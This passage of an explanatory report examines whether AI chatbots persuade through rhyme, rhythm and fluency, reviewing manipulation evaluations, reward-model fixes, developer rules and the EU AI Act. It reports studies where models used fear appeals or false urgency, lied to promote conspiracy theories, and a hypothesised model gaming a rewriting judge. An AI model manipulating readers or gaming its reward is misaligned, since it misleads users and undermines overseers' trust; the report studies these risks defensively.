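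The last test compares how often the model uses patterns when the auditor asks it to inform or to persuade, and when the claim is true or false. The subjects stay the same across all four conditions. More patterns in the persuasive texts would suggest that the model uses them to persuade, although the auditor did ask it to be persuasive. More patterns for false claims than for true ones, under the same instructions, would be more worrying, because the model might be using style in place of evidence.

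That increase could have an innocent cause. A false claim has fewer real facts to support it, so general phrases may fill more of the text. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the model the same number of supporting points for each claim and telling it to use only those. They would then have to test whether the patterned texts persuade readers.

### Existing tests of AI manipulation

Developers and research institutes already test whether AI systems can manipulate people, but the main tests don't isolate the effect of form. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the most detailed test from a developer, a set of nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. People rated a belief about public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with Gemini 3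 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured one side, and rated the belief again. Everyone could then act on their belief, for example by signing a petition about the policy.

The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in one condition, and in another gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. They then used a second language model, which they had checked against human judgments, to detect eight techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs about policy, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. How often a model uses a technique is therefore a poor guide to how well it works, which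 is a good reason to measure both for rhyme and rhythm too.

None of the eight techniques concerns rhyme, rhythm or ease of reading. The cards also differed from the conversations in content, length and interaction, so the comparison can't show what wording contributed.

Akbulut and colleagues also list several tests that involve no human readers. DarkBench (2025) tests for manipulative design, such as flattery and attempts to keep people using a product, and PersuSafety (2025) tests whether models refuse unethical requests to persuade. Such tests can show what a model writes but not whether anyone believes it. Simulated users can also mislead, since the model in the Google DeepMind studies used manipulative techniques more often in artificially generated conversations than in real ones.

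Researchers could isolate the effect of form in conversations by placing a second model between the chatbot and the reader. This model would rewrite each reply in plain or patterned wording, chosen at random for each person, without changing the claims. Only the first reply would make exactly the same claims in both versions, because people would respond differently to the two wordings and the chatbot's later replies would then differ. Researchers could therefore measure belief after the first reply as well as at the end.

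## Ways to limit persuasion by form

A model that rewrites a chatbot's replies for an experiment could also rewrite them for ordinary readers. Other remedies would change readers' habits, how developers train a system, the rules they set for it, or the law. Researchers have rarely tested any of these remedies against rhyme or rhythm, so most of the evidence comes from related problems such as length, repetition and false claims.

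### Hard-to-read print

If people check less when a text is easy to read, making it harder to read should make them check more. Alter and colleagues tested this in 2007 with three short puzzles that each suggest a wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the reader has to work out what the ball costs. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. The forum post *Low legibility of Cognitive Reflection Test dramatically improves performance?* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who reports that 90% of students made at least one mistake when the print was normal and 35% did when it was barely legible.

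That study had only 40 participants, and the advantage disappeared in the pooled results of Meyer and colleagues. The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016) gives the average scores as 1.43 out of 3 for easy print and 1.42 for hard print. Meyer and colleagues also looked for a benefit at particular levels of cognitive ability and in particular formats and settings, and found none. Hard print slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that they used the extra time to reason. Sirota and colleagues then tested whether weak number skills had hidden a benefit, and found no benefit at any skill level.

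Difficult print also creates problems for readers, especially those with poor eyesight or dyslexia. Other remedies that slow readers down may fail as difficult print did, because people can read more slowly without examining a claim more carefully.

### Restating, prompts and warnings

A reader can restate a claim in plain words before deciding whether to believe it. For example, "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" becomes "Drunk people reveal what they hide when sober". Without the rhyme, the reader can more easily notice that the saying leaves open whether all drunk people do this and whether they reveal everything they hide. Restating a claim takes a little time and works on any text.

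The evidence that restating a claim in different words limits the effect of its form is indirect. *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* found that rhyme had a weaker effect when people were cautioned to separate poetic qualities from meaning, which is a similar task. But restating a claim also repeats it, and repetition can raise belief even when the words change. Someone who restates a false claim without judging it could therefore believe it more. Turning the claim into a question and answering it before reading on is probably safer.

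Accuracy prompts ask people to rate how likely a statement is to be true. The best evidence for them is Ye and colleagues' finding that judging statements on first reading briefly protected people against the effect of repetition. An app could put such a question under a chatbot's replies. People would probably start to ignore it if it appeared every time, and it can't help a reader who knows nothing about the subject.

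General warnings are easier to provide but less precise. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spearing and others in which warnings about AI's mistakes lowered people's trust in the system but did not stop them relying on particular misleading articles. They also cite a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi, in which people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Such a label makes readers more skeptical but does not necessarily help them tell true statements from false ones. Showing the sources behind each claim gives readers more information to judge it by, but Zhang and colleagues' automatic version took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is too slow for live conversation.

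### A second system that rewrites the text

A reader could have a second AI system turn each message into a plain list of its claims and the evidence for them. For example, a chatbot might recommend a diet with the words "This isn't a diet. It's a fresh start. Eat clean, feel lean." The second system might write, "The plan cuts out processed food. The message implies that people on it lose weight, but gives no evidence." The list removes the rhyme, so the reader doesn't have to resist it and can easily see how little the message claimed.

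The main cost is error. About 12% of the model-written versions that Modzelewski and colleagues had people check failed. If each reply in a conversation had the same independent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in ten replies would be

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%.

In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, repeated AI rewriting removed details and changed how confidently texts made their claims. These are the mistakes to look for, though newer models may well make fewer of them. Dropping "probably" from a sentence could mislead a reader more than leaving in a rhyme. The second system may also have learned its own style from people's preferences, and could replace one pleasing pattern with another. Readers should therefore be able to see the original.

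Rewriting also doesn't change the number of claims, which is probably a larger source of AI persuasion than rhythm.

### Scoring style separately in training

Developers could also stop training from rewarding style in the first place. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length. The two scores together have to predict which answer people chose:

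combined score = quality score + length score.

The training pushes the length score to follow the answer's length and the quality score to be unrelated to it. The developers then discard the length score and train the language model on the quality score. In the paper's tests, this gave a better trade-off between quality and length than earlier fixes, such as subtracting points for length, even when the researchers had spent more effort tuning those fixes. The result held for two training algorithms.

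The same design could include a score for rhythm, but rhythm is much harder to measure reliably than word count. Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair of reward models addressed length and other features, but it made the bias worse for two of these features.

Separating the scores can also discard some real quality. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, because longer answers often explain more. If the quality score must be uncorrelated with length, it can reflect only the part of quality that length doesn't predict, which is 1 − 0.5², or 75%, of the variance. An answer that is longer because it warns about a dangerous drug interaction would get too little credit for the warning.

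Style can also return through features that nobody controlled for. People who like long answers because they look thorough may like headings and balanced sentences for the same reason, but ODIN controls only for length. The amount of training matters too. The earlier example, in which the squared shifts in all features add up to 4.16, can illustrate this if we assume that visible quality, length and rhythm are independent and influence the score equally.

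| Features in the score | Shift in each one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Quality, length and rhythm | 1.18 |
| Quality and rhythm | 1.44 |

If a developer removes length and trains until the model has changed by the same total amount as before, the shift in rhythm grows by 22%, even though people don't like rhythm any more than they did. The shift doesn't grow if the developer keeps the penalty fixed instead. Either way, a developer who removes one feature needs to audit the others afterwards.

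### Judging answers in a common style

Another method doesn't require a list of features. A separate model rewrites two answers in the same plain style, and people or a reward model then compare the rewritten versions. If the rewriting works, an answer's original rhythm, headings and flattering tone can't affect its score.

The danger is that the rewriting model improves a bad answer. If it removes a contradiction from an argument, the judges never see it, and the original model gets credit for reasoning it didn't do. With enough training, a model could learn to write text that looks convincing only after rewriting.

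The model would also get no reward for writing clearly, so its actual replies might become hard to read. A developer could score clarity separately by having people read the original answer and testing what they understood. This would reward a numbered list that helps people follow a recipe, but not a rhythm they merely enjoy.

### Rewarding accuracy that someone checks later

People usually rate an answer before they know whether it was right. A developer could instead ask them to rate tax advice after the tax office has replied, or check a forecast once the result is known. The case for waiting is based partly on research cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which preference training made models more likely to use persuasive rhetoric and to mislead people with true statements. Chandna and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since training improved accuracy considerably once the passages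 contained the information needed to find the right answer.

The developer wouldn't need to check every claim. Suppose smooth wording adds 0.2 points of approval to a false claim, and the developer later checks one claim in ten. The false claim then has a net loss of points on average if the penalty for failing a check is more than 0.2 / 0.1, or 2 points.

But this gives the model a reason to avoid claims that anyone could check. "Our formula supports healthy joints" is safer than a figure for pain relief, so vague answers would need a penalty too. Checking claims later is also slow, and advice can turn out well or badly by luck. True answers might stay just as rhythmic, since this method only makes rhythm less useful for getting false claims accepted.

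### Developers' rules on manipulation

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's main description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists being non-manipulative as one part of honesty (quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Claude may try to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. One warning sign is that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. These rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, but whether it writes a persuasive slogan for someone else depends mainly on the harm the slogan could do.

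OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The current version, which OpenAI introduced on October 29, 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) says the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

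The new version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's red lines, its firmest commitments, have not changed. They include not letting anyone use OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation (OpenAI, 2025, *Model Spec*).

Neither document seems to rule out pleasing rhythm in itself. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Rhythm is neither a reason nor a lie, so it does not fit either description well.

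Anthropic's warning sign is more helpful here. A chatbot could comfortably tell a user that it used rhyme to make a claim easier to remember, but not that it did so to make the user believe the claim without evidence. Judging by their answers, the students in the 1999 experiment would have objected to rhyme being used to replace evidence.

Habits from training are harder to judge. A model may write balanced sentences because people rated them highly, without aiming to exploit a bias, and the sentences may still influence the user. A rule about what a model tries to do wouldn't cover this. The new Model Spec also drops most of OpenAI's detailed guidance on style, which makes a specific rule about rhythm less likely.

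Writing a rule down also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, as Constantin reports, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) tests how well models follow their developers' published rules, but this kind of test requires rules clear enough that people can tell when a model has broken them.

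Rules about content have better evidence behind them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. Systems that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief. Participants rated the systems that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative, so training on those ratings would have rewarded promoting conspiracies.

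Instructing a system to give only accurate information made it much less persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories. The instruction was about content, and the system presumably still wrote fluently, so fluency alone probably did not account for most of its persuasiveness. The system may also have argued less forcefully, which would make the effect of removing false claims look larger than it was. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Corrections afterwards reversed the increase in belief.

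### The EU prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems. It applies only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
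3. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the rules on fines since August 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, but the proposal left this ban in force.

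In 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's prohibitions; the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the law. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's ability to choose. Under the guidelines, a system could fall under the ban even if nobody intended it to manipulate people, for instance because it learned to exploit human feedback during training. This is similar to the worry about preference training, but the ban's other conditions would still have to be met.

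A public health agency might use an AI system to spread the slogan "Cover your sneeze to stop disease". People can hear the rhyme, so it is hardly subliminal, although they may not realise that it affects how true the slogan seems. Even if a court called the slogan manipulative, covering a sneeze does nobody significant harm. The guidelines give a stronger example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. They conclude that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, even if quitting is unpleasant.

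A chatbot might sell a "detox" supplement known to damage the liver. In one version, it hides the risk behind the line "Gentle on you, tough on toxins". In another, it keeps the rhythm but drops the word "gentle" and states the risk plainly before anyone buys.

| Condition | Health slogan | Seller hides the risk | Seller states the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned type of technique | Probably not | Yes, deception | Doubtful |
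| Informed decision appreciably impaired | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Different decision as a result | Possibly | Yes, for some buyers | Possibly, for a few |
| Significant harm likely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likely result | Allowed | Banned | Not banned by this article |

Consumer and product safety law could still stop the seller who states the risk. But the comparison suggests that the article would rarely apply to persuasion by form alone. Suppose a catchy rhythm raised the share of a million customers who buy a harmful product from 10% to 11%. The product would gain 10,000 buyers, but no individual buyer's judgment would seem appreciably impaired. The article covers effects on groups of people, but it is unclear whether a court would count a small average effect as material distortion.

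### The value of clear and memorable wording

The strongest objection to all these remedies is that clear and memorable wording also helps people learn true things. Many health campaigns teach the signs of a stroke with the word FAST, which stands for face, arms, speech and time. A more cautious paragraph would be harder to recall in an emergency. Teachers use rhymes such as "Thirty days hath September" for the same reason. A chatbot that avoided every pleasing phrase would be a worse teacher, and people who wanted to mislead others could use another chatbot.

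Removing patterned wording could also lead readers to accept fewer true claims. Suppose a chatbot makes 900 true claims and 100 false ones, and patterned wording raises acceptance from 70% to 76% for true claims and from 40% to 47% for false ones, as in the invented example used to explain discernment. Without the patterns, a reader would accept 54 fewer true claims and 7 fewer false ones. Removing them would be worthwhile only if accepting a false claim did nearly eight times as much harm as accepting a true one did good. That might be the case for claims about the safety of a drug, but probably not for claims about the length of a month. The balance would be very different for a source that is mostly wrong.

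One option is to limit form only where it makes a claim seem more certain than the evidence justifies. For example, "Cover your sneeze to stop disease" overstates the benefit, but changing "stop" to "slow" makes it accurate and keeps the rhyme. When the evidence is weak and a mistake could do serious harm, the chatbot should write plainly and state the uncertainty. This approach keeps most of the benefit of form for teaching. But someone has to judge the evidence, and on disputed political questions that gives a developer a great deal of influence over which side gets the memorable phrases.

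Disclosure avoids that problem. Labeling a slogan as rhyming would be useless, because anyone can hear the rhyme, but people may not know that rhyme can affect their judgment. The caution experiment suggests that telling them would help somewhat. Readers would soon ignore a notice on every message, so it would be more useful for developers to publish how their training changes a model's style and whether that style makes readers more likely to believe false claims. Outside researchers could then test the results.

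The easiest option is to leave form alone, which is reasonable if the effects are as small as those for A-B-B-A sentences. People have always had to deal with eloquent speakers. But readers may not adjust to a chatbot's polish on their own, and even a small effect matters when many people are making decisions about their health or money.

On present evidence, leaving form alone is the best choice for everyday writing, because the benefits of clear prose are better established than the harm. Limiting form to what the evidence supports is worth the effort when a false belief could injure someone or cost them their savings. In those cases, a developer can start by instructing the model to be accurate, which already has experimental support and doesn't require measuring rhythm.
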